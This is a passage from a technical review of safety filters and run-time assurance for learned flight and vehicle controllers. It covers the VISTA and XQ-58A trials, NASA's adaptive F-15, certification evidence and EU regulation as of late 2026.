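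The clamp is safe in the model, where the load factor approaches its commanded value without passing it. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, and the load factor overshoots. Singletary and colleagues say they could have clamped the command a little below the limit, or used a better actuator model and treated the load factor as a state to protect. They chose simplicity, which seems reasonable for a limit as low as 4 g on a fighter. The same overshoot would be more serious if the limit were the maximum load the wings could bear.

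For the other limits, they cite theorems on reduced-order models, which give practical guarantees when the real machine tracks the simple model closely enough. They do not work out how closely the VISTA tracks their model or how large a violation of these limits to expect. The flights show only that the simplified model was good enough for these manoeuvres.

### Bouncing off the floor

Near the altitude limits the aircraft bounced gently, most clearly for about 50 seconds while the pilot pushed down against the altitude floor. Simulations of blended filters had shown the same fault. The table above suggests how it arises. At λ = 0.5 the blend sends 1 g, which stops the nose from dropping further but doesn't raise it, so the aircraft keeps descending. As the margin shrinks, λ rises and the backup pulls the nose up. The margin then grows, λ falls and the pilot's push takes over again.

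A sharper blend or a stronger backup would reduce the oscillation but take control away from the pilot more abruptly. Singletary and colleagues chose to leave the pilot more authority. They also found the filter conservative near the floor, where it began to act relatively far from the limit. A more efficient backup manoeuvre might make it less conservative.

Fourteen independent repeats of one test without a failure would be consistent with a failure probability of up to 19 per cent. The 14 test points instead tested different limits, with much the same aircraft and conditions each time. The pilot's attempts to break the filter, which often lasted for minutes, are stronger evidence because they would have exposed many faults that an ordinary flight would miss.

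Singletary is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, a company that sells safety filters of this kind, so he has a financial interest in the result. The article reports the overshoots, oscillation and lost speed, which counts in its favour, but an independent team should still repeat the trials.

Guardrails had no learned components. According to the article's introduction, the work demonstrates supervision of both human pilots and AI-based flight controllers, but a human pilot gave the commands in every flight it reports. A trained network might be a harder test because it can reverse its commands many times a second and may expose a weakness in the filter that a test pilot would never think of.

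### Learned agents behind simple limits

By then, such networks had been flying the same aircraft for almost two years. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reports that learned agents controlled the VISTA in 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some fought simulated opponents at close range and others beyond visual range. In September 2023 an agent flew a mock dogfight against a human pilot in another aircraft.

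In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat while the agents responded to a simulated threat. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls during the flight.

*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, by agents that used data from an infrared sensor. In July, DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that an agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. The kit required no changes to the jet's core software.

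None of these accounts mentions a barrier or Lyapunov function. A system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s protects the VISTA. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The Test Pilot School replaced much of the VISTA's hardware and software in 2022 but did not change the safety trips.

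Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots", yet the school could classify every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16. Calspan, a contractor on the aircraft, says that the unmodified safety systems are the ultimate protection and that a safety pilot is always on board to disengage the software under test.

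This choice makes sense. A trip compares a measurement with a fixed number, so it needs no model of the agent and no prediction of its behavior. Trips also have a record of more than two decades. Because a trip doesn't depend on the agent, engineers can change the agent without repeating the safety work. An official quoted by AFRL says the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. A new barrier filter would itself be experimental, so the test team would need an older, simpler safeguard to protect the aircraft from it.

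Each trip, however, interrupts the test and needs a human to take over. Guardrails let the pilot fly along the limit and gave control back when he turned away. That would be valuable in an aircraft that has to complete a mission, but it matters less in a test programme, where the crew can set up the manoeuvre again.

### Where simple limits fall short

The XQ-58A carries no pilot, so it depended more on its limits for safety. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas describe the preparations for its July 2023 flight, the first time learned agents flew a drone of the largest US military class. The agents, trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, chose the load factor, roll rate and throttle.

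The drone's computer clipped each command to a permitted range. If speed or altitude passed a limit, the computer disconnected the agent, levelled the wings and nose, and handed control to a remote pilot. The agent was also set to disconnect itself at its own limits, and the remote pilot could disconnect it at any time.

Bowers and Thomas examined this arrangement with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that looks for ways in which commands and feedback between people, software and machines can lead to an accident. They treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time. They concluded that the protection was "effective but imperfect", and found three weaknesses:

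- The command limits checked each command separately, with no memory. An agent could combine two permitted commands into a dangerous manoeuvre, or swing between extremes in a growing oscillation.
- The engineers could not easily change the speed and altitude limits, so they could test the automatic disconnection only by flying to the real limits.
- The remote pilot's display did not directly show whether the agent was in control. "Autonomy mode" could be on while the agent was not flying.

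To address the first weakness, Bowers and Thomas recommend a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres, as a barrier filter is meant to do. Guardrails checks the path that the aircraft can still take, which depends on speed, attitude and position together. Its load-factor clamp, however, is the same kind of command limit as the drone's. The VISTA trials also avoided the second weakness, because their floor was an imaginary line thousands of feet above the ground and the pilot could safely try to fly below it.

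The test team dealt with some of the weaknesses through procedures, because the drone's design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas call this heavy-handed and would rather see the analysis done during design.

No published flight of a full-size aircraft appears to have put a learned agent under a barrier filter, but engineers have planned one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyses the hazards of a flight test in which a network trained by reinforcement learning would rejoin a formation, with barrier functions to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence. It compares the plan with Have Raider, an earlier test of a conventional controller on the VISTA. In Have Raider, the automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection.

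### Networks that learned in the air

In 2006, NASA flew a piloted F-15 using learned control backed by a mathematical proof.

The idea of a self-adjusting flight controller goes back to the early 1950s. Research declined after the crash of the X-15, a rocket-powered aircraft, and picked up again in the 1990s, when engineers began to use neural networks to cope with damage and other unexpected changes. NASA and Boeing ran the largest programme from 1999 to 2009. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) traces its stages.

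In 1999 the F-15 flew with neural networks trained beforehand. The networks estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls and to the air, and according to Tech Briefs, a control law used these estimates to compute its settings in real time. In 2003 the networks updated their estimates during flight, but the controller did not use the updates, so the learning did not affect how the aircraft flew.

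The flights from 2006 closed that loop. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, describe the design. A reference model turned the pilot's stick movements into the response that a well-behaved aircraft would give. A conventional controller worked out the commands to achieve it and corrected the remaining error. The network learned to add a further correction:

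correction = WᵀB, with W′ = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

B lists the inputs, such as roll rate and pilot commands, and W lists the weights the network applies to them. Z measures the error between the aircraft's response and the reference model. The positive gain G sets how fast the weights change. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero, which helps stop them from growing indefinitely. Unlike the agents on the VISTA, the network kept learning while the pilot flew.

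The Lyapunov proof for this scheme guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded, but not that the error will be small enough to fly with. An aircraft that rocks from side to side, for example, has a bounded error. The proof concerns the learning rule and doesn't define a safe set of altitudes, speeds or loads, so it gives much weaker assurance than a valid barrier function would.

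### A bounded error that the pilots disliked

The engineers simulated damage in software. In one kind of test, they made the aircraft less stable by changing the movement of the canards, small surfaces near the nose. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the network generally improved pitch control in these tests, and that a pilot found the aircraft "much more predictable" with it switched on.

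In the other kind, they froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and help to control roll. Pulling the stick then gave only half the expected pitching effect and also rolled the aircraft. Pilots rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. For precise formation flying, their average ratings were:

| Controller | Average rating with frozen stabilator |
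|---|---|
| No network | 4 |
| First network | 5 |
| Improved network | 3 |

The first network made things worse, and one pilot's rating went from 4 without it to 7 with it. It tended to cause pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging. Bosworth describes an "interesting interaction" between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. Both were learning to control the same damaged aircraft at the same time.

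Burken and colleagues traced much of the trouble to one of the network's inputs, the output of the conventional controller. This input depended on the same error as the learning signal Z, and the two usually had the same sign, so the input's weight tended to grow in one direction. Signals between the network and the flight computer also arrived 50 to 60 milliseconds late, which caused errors that no correction could remove. As the weight grew, the controller reacted more strongly and the aircraft oscillated, which produced more error for the network to learn from. This could continue even after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

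The first design also had dead zones, ranges of small errors that did not trigger learning, so that the network would not adapt while the aircraft was healthy. Engineers set them at 120 per cent of the errors seen in simulations without damage. In one flight, the dead zone for a roll input was so wide that the network learned mostly in the first two seconds after the failure and very little during the later oscillation.

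The improved version dropped the faulty input, used smaller and simpler dead zones, learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres and let unused weights decay. With the stabilator frozen, the largest roll-rate error in a series of banking turns fell from about 14 degrees per second without a network to 7. The improvement in tracking is clear, but the average ratings come from only a few pilots, and Burken and colleagues say a definitive rating would need more data.

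Both networks used a learning scheme with the same Lyapunov guarantee, but one worsened the handling and the other improved it. The engineers found through flight tests that the difference came from the choice of inputs, the delay and the dead zones.

### A limit that acted too late

NASA did not rely on the proof for safety. The network ran on a single processor with no backup, so the engineers mainly feared a fault that would drive a control surface hard to one side and hold it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how the engineers dealt with this risk.

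The engineers' first monitor resembled the VISTA's trips, switching the network off when a measurement such as load factor, roll rate or altitude passed a fixed limit. When they inserted a pitch-up fault, apparently in simulation, the monitor acted at 6 g, but the aircraft still reached about 10.5 g because of its momentum. With a roll fault, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, although the engineers found the response unacceptable.

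Like the naive rule for the car and the wall, the 6 g limit acts too late. Trips can still work well if engineers set them far enough inside the real limits to allow for the delay before the aircraft recovers. Gray told The Air Current that after a trip on the VISTA, things at first "still look like they're going bad" and then slowly improve.

Larson and colleagues therefore added a "floating limiter", a window that moved with the network's command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces allowed, but the window moved slowly. A command that kept moving in one direction soon reached the edge, where the limiter held it back and stopped the network from learning. If the command stayed there for a tenth to a quarter of a second, depending on the axis, the system returned to the conventional controls. With the same pitch fault, the load factor now peaked at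 about 2.3 g.

The limiter takes the network's past behavior into account, unlike the command limits used on the XQ-58A some fifteen years later. It is still far simpler than a barrier filter and contains no model of the aircraft.

To check it, the engineers repeated each simulated manoeuvre, inserting the fault half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. They generally flew only the conditions in which the simulated load stayed below 80 per cent of the structure's design limit. Bosworth reports that in flight the safety system disengaged the network only after very aggressive pilot inputs, and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning.

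### After the F-15

The programme ended when NASA retired the aircraft in January 2009. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, conclude that the design's complexity and its unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions were serious concerns, particularly for aircraft with people on board. NASA's next project looked for simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could verify more easily. Neither Emami and colleagues nor the NASA engineers report that the F-15's controller entered service.

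That doesn't rule out service elsewhere. Burken and colleagues cite flight tests of an adaptive autopilot on precision-guided munitions, which Sharma and Lavretsky published in 2006. Adaptive control is easier to introduce on a guided bomb than on an airliner, because the bomb flies only once and has no pilot who might be confused by the controller's behavior. But flight tests don't establish that the autopilot entered production, and an adaptive autopilot need not contain a neural network.

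A more recent system, SAFE, flew on the VISTA. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes SAFE as a system that corrects an aircraft's flight controls in real time and can be added to existing software. The company says SAFE links to machine-learning methods, but it plans "online learning" for the next version, so it is unclear how much the system learned in flight. The article gives no flight data and mentions no stability proof. The NASA reports from more than fifteen years ago are still much better evidence because they include pilot ratings and explain what went wrong.

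## What approval for use demands

Every full-size aircraft in the flight trials had a pilot, in the cockpit or on the ground, who could take over. A product for public use may have no such person. Before a regulator approves it, the developer must argue in writing that it is safe enough for its intended use and back each step with evidence. A barrier theorem can supply some of the steps, but most of the argument concerns what the theorem assumes or leaves out.

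### Hazards and requirements

An approval case usually starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic account of what could go wrong and how. Papers on barrier functions rarely include one, but Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) did so in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*. Their analysis covers the planned flight test in which a barrier filter would supervise a learned controller as it joins a formation. They started from five kinds of loss, ranging from death or injury to a failed mission, and identified six hazards that could lead to them.

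| Hazard | Main protection in the plan | Does the barrier theorem help? |
|---|---|---|
| Coming too close to another aircraft or the ground | Barrier filter for the lead aircraft; a minimum altitude for the ground | Partly |
| Losing control | Monitor with limits on airspeed, angle of attack and so on | No |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | Barrier filter with a geofence | Yes |
| Manoeuvring hard enough to hurt the pilot or damage the aircraft | The same monitor | No |
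| Losing the test data | Data storage | No |
| Failing to fly the planned test | Planning and crew | No |

The theorem only partly addresses the first hazard, because the filter keeps the aircraft away from its leader but not from other traffic. If another aircraft comes near, the safety pilot takes over.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues also list 14 common causes, which are conditions that could lead to one or more of the hazards. Loss of satellite positioning, failed sensors and interrupted data links can each cause a collision or a departure from the permitted airspace, the two hazards the filter is meant to prevent. The list also includes icing, another aircraft's jet wash, a distracted or unconscious pilot, and an attacker who gains control of the aircraft.

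The plan also defines an operating range. The aircraft would fly in daylight and good visibility, in a formation of two, behind a leader flying a manoeuvre planned in advance. If conditions changed, the pilots would end the test. The safe set limits the numbers in the state x, such as distance and speed, while the operating range limits what x leaves out, such as weather, light and traffic. The delivery robot described earlier has a barrier that assumes pedestrians walk in straight lines, so its operating range should probably exclude playgrounds.

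Engineers then turn each hazard into requirements and keep a record that links every requirement to its hazard, the code that meets it and the test that checks it. A hand-written barrier filter suits this system well. The car's filter contains the stopping distance, v²/(2a), because the car must always be able to stop, and a reviewer can check that the term is right. A trained network has no line of code that corresponds to this term.

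Machine learning is a problem for existing aviation standards. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes machine-learning functions as inferred from data instead of hard-coded from requirements. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) reviews whether the standards for aircraft software and hardware suit machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need.

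The EU's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), wants evidence about the data as well as the finished model, because the model's behaviour depends on how it learned. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected and labelled the data, and whether the data represent the conditions of use. It also suggests asking what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme cases, and how the operator will notice if performance declines in service.

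For a learned barrier such as ORN-CBF, a computer-checked proof cannot establish whether the data, 20,000 maps of a simulated warehouse, represent the buildings where the robot will work.

The theorem is still valuable in an approval case. It turns an open-ended claim, that the car will not hit the wall, into a list of conditions that engineers can check one at a time. For a robust version of the car's filter, the list might be:

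- The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² within 0.2 seconds of a command.
- The distance measurement is never wrong by more than half a metre.
- The computer updates the command at least 20 times a second.
- The program computes the formula correctly.

The case must also explain what happens when one of these conditions fails, for instance when the radar stops detecting objects or the computer crashes, because the theorem applies only when all the conditions hold.

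### Three billion hours

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone takes three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 820 years.

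| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Test hours without a failure | Time for one machine running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 an hour | 3 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The freeway trials of the RAV4's barrier filter included about three hours of driving, enough to reach the top row. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement in the bottom row to about 4.7 billion hours, and a software change could make the hours already flown irrelevant. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite hundreds of billions of hours for autonomous controllers.

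Engineers therefore combine a smaller amount of testing with an analysis of how the system is put together. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers and can fly on either. If each fails once in 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that each computer meets its rate takes 96,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 computers on a test bench can complete in 40 days.

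The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Two computers that run the same program will fail together if the program contains an error, and a faulty sensor that feeds both will give both bad data. Hazard analysts therefore put much of their effort into common causes of failure.

A safety filter allows a similar calculation. Suppose a learned controller issues a potentially fatal command once in 1,000 hours and the filter misses one such command in a million. The combined rate is one fatal failure in a billion hours. Engineers could support the controller's figure with 3,000 hours free of such commands, and the filter's with three million failed attempts to defeat it, mostly in simulation.

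However, the learned controller may keep creating the one situation the filter handles badly, just as an aggressive controller keeps a machine at the edge of its safe set. The simulated attempts may also contain the same errors about the machine as the filter. The calculation shows why engineers like this architecture, but a regulator would want to know where both figures came from.

### Run-time assurance in practice

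Run-time assurance means supervising an unverified controller with a simpler trusted system. The supervisor may switch to a backup controller, a design known as the Simplex architecture, or it may adjust the command slightly, as a CBF-QP does. The standards organization ASTM International publishes F3269, a practice for aircraft that describes how to surround a complex function with trusted monitors and recovery functions. A barrier function is one way to build such a monitor.

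Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that checking the supervisor doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they change the controller. They consider run-time assurance a near-term route to certification for autonomous controllers. They develop the method themselves, but the VISTA's safety trips support part of their view, since the trips let engineers update learned agents within hours. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller.

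NASA's tests on small drones show how much a working system needs besides a barrier condition. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe an independent system that watched over a commercial autopilot on an eight-rotor drone. It responded to several kinds of trouble:

| Problem | When the system acts | Response |
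|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | The drone is within 50 feet (15 metres) | Hover |
| Lost radio link | The pilot's signal disappears | Fly to a chosen landing point |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight remain | Land immediately |
| Poor satellite navigation | Too few satellites, or a position uncertainty of 10 metres | Land immediately |
| Possible crash outside the geofence | The drone would fall across the boundary if it lost all power | Land immediately |

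A barrier function could do the job of the obstacle and geofence monitors, but the other monitors handle failures that most barrier theorems assume don't happen. The response also depends on which systems still work. The software allows the drone to hover only if navigation is working, because a drone that doesn't know its position cannot hold it. It always allows an immediate landing. If a barrier filter had only one backup manoeuvre, its designers would have to ensure that the manoeuvre didn't rely on the sensor that had just failed.

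The team first made 61 flights in which the system only recorded what it would have done, then 54 in which it took control. The buildings and crowds existed only in software, and the researchers did not disable motors or the autopilot in the air. After each response, a pilot steered the drone past the hazard and restarted the automatic flight. The tests therefore show that the system chose and triggered the right responses, but give less evidence about how it would cope with a real motor failure.

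### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Run-time assurance is already in service on a full-size jet. Since late 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It compares a digital map of the terrain with the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself and then returns control to the pilot.

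Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g. His jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called "recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of that descent, the jet would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

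The Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin flight-tested the technology for years before it entered service. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin have since credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

Auto GCAS resembles a backup CBF in which h(x) is the smallest clearance above the terrain along the predicted pull-up. But Auto GCAS leaves the pilot's command alone until h reaches a set margin, then replaces it completely. It does not limit how fast h may fall before that point, so it needs no gradient or quadratic program.

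For a car approaching the wall at a steady 10 m/s, the equivalent system would do nothing until the car was 10 metres away (plus a margin), and then brake fully. The CBF-QP described earlier, with γ = 1, would start to slow the car at 20 metres.

The late, abrupt response suits a fighter because pilots fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that resisted them on every low pass. Auto GCAS was also required to recover without harming the pilot or the aircraft. A barrier filter that acts early, as Guardrails did near its altitude floor, would be gentler but might annoy pilots more.

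Auto GCAS was also easier to justify than a filter for a learned controller would be. If it fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without it. Ten saves in ten emergencies would be consistent with a failure probability of up to 26 per cent, but a system that worked three times out of four would still be well worth having. Approval depends more on how often it acts when it shouldn't. A filter for an untrusted learned controller has to meet a much higher standard, because the controller is acceptable only if the filter works.

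Auto GCAS contains no learned component. Its record is good evidence that engineers can get a predictive safety system into service, but it doesn't show whether they could do the same with a learned one.

### The rules in late 2026

Rules for learned components are still incomplete in most fields where barrier and Lyapunov functions might be useful. The table gives the main European developments as of early December 2026.

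| Field | Rule or standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA's general requirements for AI | Proposed in November 2025; not final in September 2026 |
| Aviation | ED-324/ARP6983, on machine learning in aircraft | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |
| Aviation | Report on applying ED-324 to reinforcement learning | Draft, due in June 2027 |
| Machinery, including industrial robots | Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
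| Machinery, including industrial robots | Further safety requirements for AI | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles | AI Act | Works mainly through separate vehicle rules |
| Medical devices | AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

In aviation, EASA's first proposal covers AI that assists or cooperates with people. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March, and the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

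Guidance on reinforcement learning is further behind. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers it for the first time, along with systems that operate without a person present. Consultation on the draft ended in August.

The technical standard has also been delayed. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, has worked on machine learning since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) expected to publish the standard, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December, and lists the work on reinforcement learning as a separate "gap analysis". This suggests that the first edition will not fully cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the kind researchers most often put behind barrier filters. A barrier network trained on precomputed answers, like ORN-CBF, may fit the standard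 more easily.

The Machinery Regulation requires stricter assessment of some learned safety components in industrial robots and other machines. A European Parliament summary describes these components as having "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not define this phrase. The phrase clearly covers a safety filter that keeps learning during use. It is less clear whether it covers networks whose weights are fixed after training, which include most of the learned barriers described so far.

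An amending law, in force since July 2026, moves the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in machinery into the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers will no longer need a separate assessment under each law, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organization concerned with occupational risks. EUROGIP also notes that standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation were not yet available in August. The general safety requirements still apply, so manufacturers must meet them without an agreed method for showing that a learned component complies.

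The amendment also changes the definition of a safety component. The new definition, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A learned barrier filter in a product meets this definition. AI used only to improve performance or convenience does not, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

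This is harder to apply to a learned controller behind a hand-designed filter. The developer could argue that the controller only improves performance, because the filter stops its dangerous commands. A regulator could reply that the controller's failure is harmless only while the filter works. The legal outcome would probably depend on the evidence for the filter, and so could depend on whether the barrier theorem's assumptions hold.

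Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to aircraft and cars, whose own regulators are supposed to build the Act's requirements into separate rules. For road vehicles, engineers already use ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronics, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A barrier filter needs both kinds of analysis because its computer can crash, and because a filter that is working as designed may still brake too late if its model is wrong. Since 2024, ISO/PAS 8800 has also covered AI in road vehicles.

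Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, medical devices must meet the requirements for high-risk AI as well as their own safety law. For a learned insulin controller, that would mean evidence about its training data and human oversight in addition to the usual medical evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers seek advance approval for specified changes to AI in a device. This could suit a controller that adapts to its patients, if the manufacturer can say beforehand what may change and how it will test the result.

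Even where the legal requirements are settled, the standards that explain how to meet them are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for the Act in October 2026, but it covers quality management, so it gives engineers little help in deciding how much evidence a learned barrier needs.

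### Explanations that are not mathematical

Missing rules help explain why companies have not sold products with learned barriers, but not why researchers have run so few trials, since experiments can go ahead without a finished standard. For example, learned agents have flown the VISTA test aircraft since 2022.

In aviation, the evidence clearly supports limited access to vehicles as an explanation for small samples. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe their candidate test aircraft as one-of-a-kind national assets with "exorbitant replacement costs", and note that losing one would also prevent other research. They planned to begin with a simulated lead aircraft, partly to avoid the cost of flying a second jet. The explanation is weaker for cars, because Gunter and colleagues used an ordinary Toyota and drove it on public roads for hours. The cost of trained drivers, insurance and staff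 may have kept their sample small, but that is conjecture.

Liability is also a plausible explanation, but there is less evidence for it. The University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* reports that insurance, compliance and workplace rules keep uncertified systems out of regulated factories. The company's chief executive says that without certification its technology "doesn't leave the lab". This is a commercial position, since he has a product to sell and the university is the company's partner. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage universities from testing learned barriers on heavy vehicles, but these statements are about sales and don't show that it does.

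Academic rewards may also help explain why demonstrations use so few trials. A researcher with a new theorem can publish after ten successful robot runs and may gain little from doing 290 more. Kim observes that published demonstrations typically rest on 10 to 100 trials, which fits this explanation but would also fit a shortage of time, money or robots. The role of academic rewards is therefore a reasonable guess that hasn't been tested against these other causes.

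The best-supported explanation is that simpler safeguards are often good enough. The VISTA's trips protect it from learned agents, and Auto GCAS saves pilots without a barrier condition. In factories, Sensory Robotics' SR-1 uses 3D vision to create safety zones around a robot arm and adjusts the arm's movements when people approach. The article about it mentions no barrier function. The SR-1 is certified under UL 1740, a robot safety standard, and under ISO 13849 at Performance Level d, which corresponds to between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours. According to the university, certification examines what happens when a sensor or controller fails and whether the system then fails safely, which a barrier theorem does not cover.

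These examples show that developers have workable alternatives to barrier filters, but not that developers compared the two and found the alternatives cheaper. Simple safeguards also have drawbacks. Sensory Robotics says a conventional safety stop can halt a production line for up to ten minutes. If that is typical, a factory would have good reason to pay for a filter that slows a robot smoothly, as long as someone can show that it protects people as well as the stop does.

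## Research that would close the gap

Factories and regulators need evidence that doesn't yet exist before they accept a learned filter in place of a simple stop. Several researchers who build or review these filters have proposed further work, mostly on data, models and reporting. They say less about tests on heavy machines, so the list of missing tests below comes mainly from what earlier trials left undone.

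### Data, hidden states and benchmarks

Kushwaha and Biron call it an open question how much data a learner needs before its barrier or Lyapunov function can have a formal guarantee. An answer would let an engineer determine in advance whether, for example, 20,000 maps of a simulated warehouse are enough. They mention one attempt to make the problem easier, almost Lyapunov conditions, which let the Lyapunov function V rise in small regions of the state space, but they say nobody has established how much data is enough even under these conditions.

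Training on more samples may not be enough to make a learned barrier valid. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* that a learned barrier can fit its training data and still fail the condition on its rate of change. Labelled states indicate where the barrier function h should be positive, but whether the controller can keep it positive depends on the slope of h. One useful experiment would be to train the same small network on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 states, run a verifier on each version, and record how much of the safe set violates the condition. This would take little computation for systems with up to four state variables, but the results may not carry over to larger ones.

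Kushwaha and Biron also want guarantees for machines that observe only part of their state. For example, the sensors on a car approaching a parked van cannot detect whether a child is standing behind it. The controller has to work with a belief, meaning a set of possible states and their probabilities, and the barrier has to keep the car safe for every state the controller cannot rule out. If the van is 10 metres away and the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the car can travel at no more than 10 m/s if it is to stop in time, whether or not there is a child. This requirement could make a car drive very slowly past every row of parked vehicles. The belief also takes many more numbers to describe than the state, which makes both training and proof harder. Kushwaha and Biron see promise in networks with memory, but say that these lack rigorous guarantees so far.

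Third, they propose that researchers share benchmarks, preferably Safe-Control-Gym, which also supplies standard controllers for comparison. Zhao and colleagues agree that common evaluation is "urgently needed", because most studies rely on isolated cases. They want benchmarks that cover different kinds of uncertainty, system sizes and applications. These benchmarks would be more realistic if they included recorded errors from real machines, such as the truck's braking errors, which anyone could replay in a simulator.

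### Brakes that respond late

Gunter and colleagues want filters that take actuator delay into account, but such filters tend to need more information about the vehicle ahead. Their own barrier, h = s − 2v, shows why. Suppose the car's real acceleration a follows the command u with a lag ξ, so that a′ = (u − a)/ξ. The rate of change of h is now v_L − v − 2a, which does not contain u. Differentiating once more gives

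h″ = a_L − a − 2(u − a)/ξ

Both the command and a_L, the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, appear. Radar measures distance and relative speed, so software has to estimate a_L from changes in speed. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, two readings a tenth of a second apart can misstate the acceleration by 2 m/s². Taking the readings a second apart reduces this error to 0.2 m/s², but the estimate is then about half a second old.

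According to a profile by the Link Lab at the University of Virginia, Gunter has since fitted a model with lag to his road data and found that the resulting filter needed the other vehicles' accelerations. Including lag therefore replaces an error in the model with an error in estimating those accelerations, and which is worse depends on the car and its sensors. A radio link would remove much of the estimation error, but only when the vehicle ahead has one too.

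Chen, Molnar and Orosz (2025), in *Feasible Safe Connected Cruise Control with Backstepping Control Barrier Functions*, avoid the problem by allowing for the vehicle ahead to stop dead. Their barrier is

h = D − D_sf − v²/(2μ₁) − (a + μ₁)²/(2μ₂)

D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and D_sf is the smallest distance allowed. The third term is the stopping distance at a braking rate of μ₁, and the last term adds distance while braking is below that rate. They prove that the filter never commands more braking than the car can deliver if the car's maximum braking rate is at least μ₁ + ξμ₂v_max/μ₁, where v_max is the top speed. With their values (μ₁ = 6, μ₂ = 0.8, a lag ξ of 0.6 seconds and a top speed of 25 m/s), this minimum is exactly the 8 m/s² they assume.

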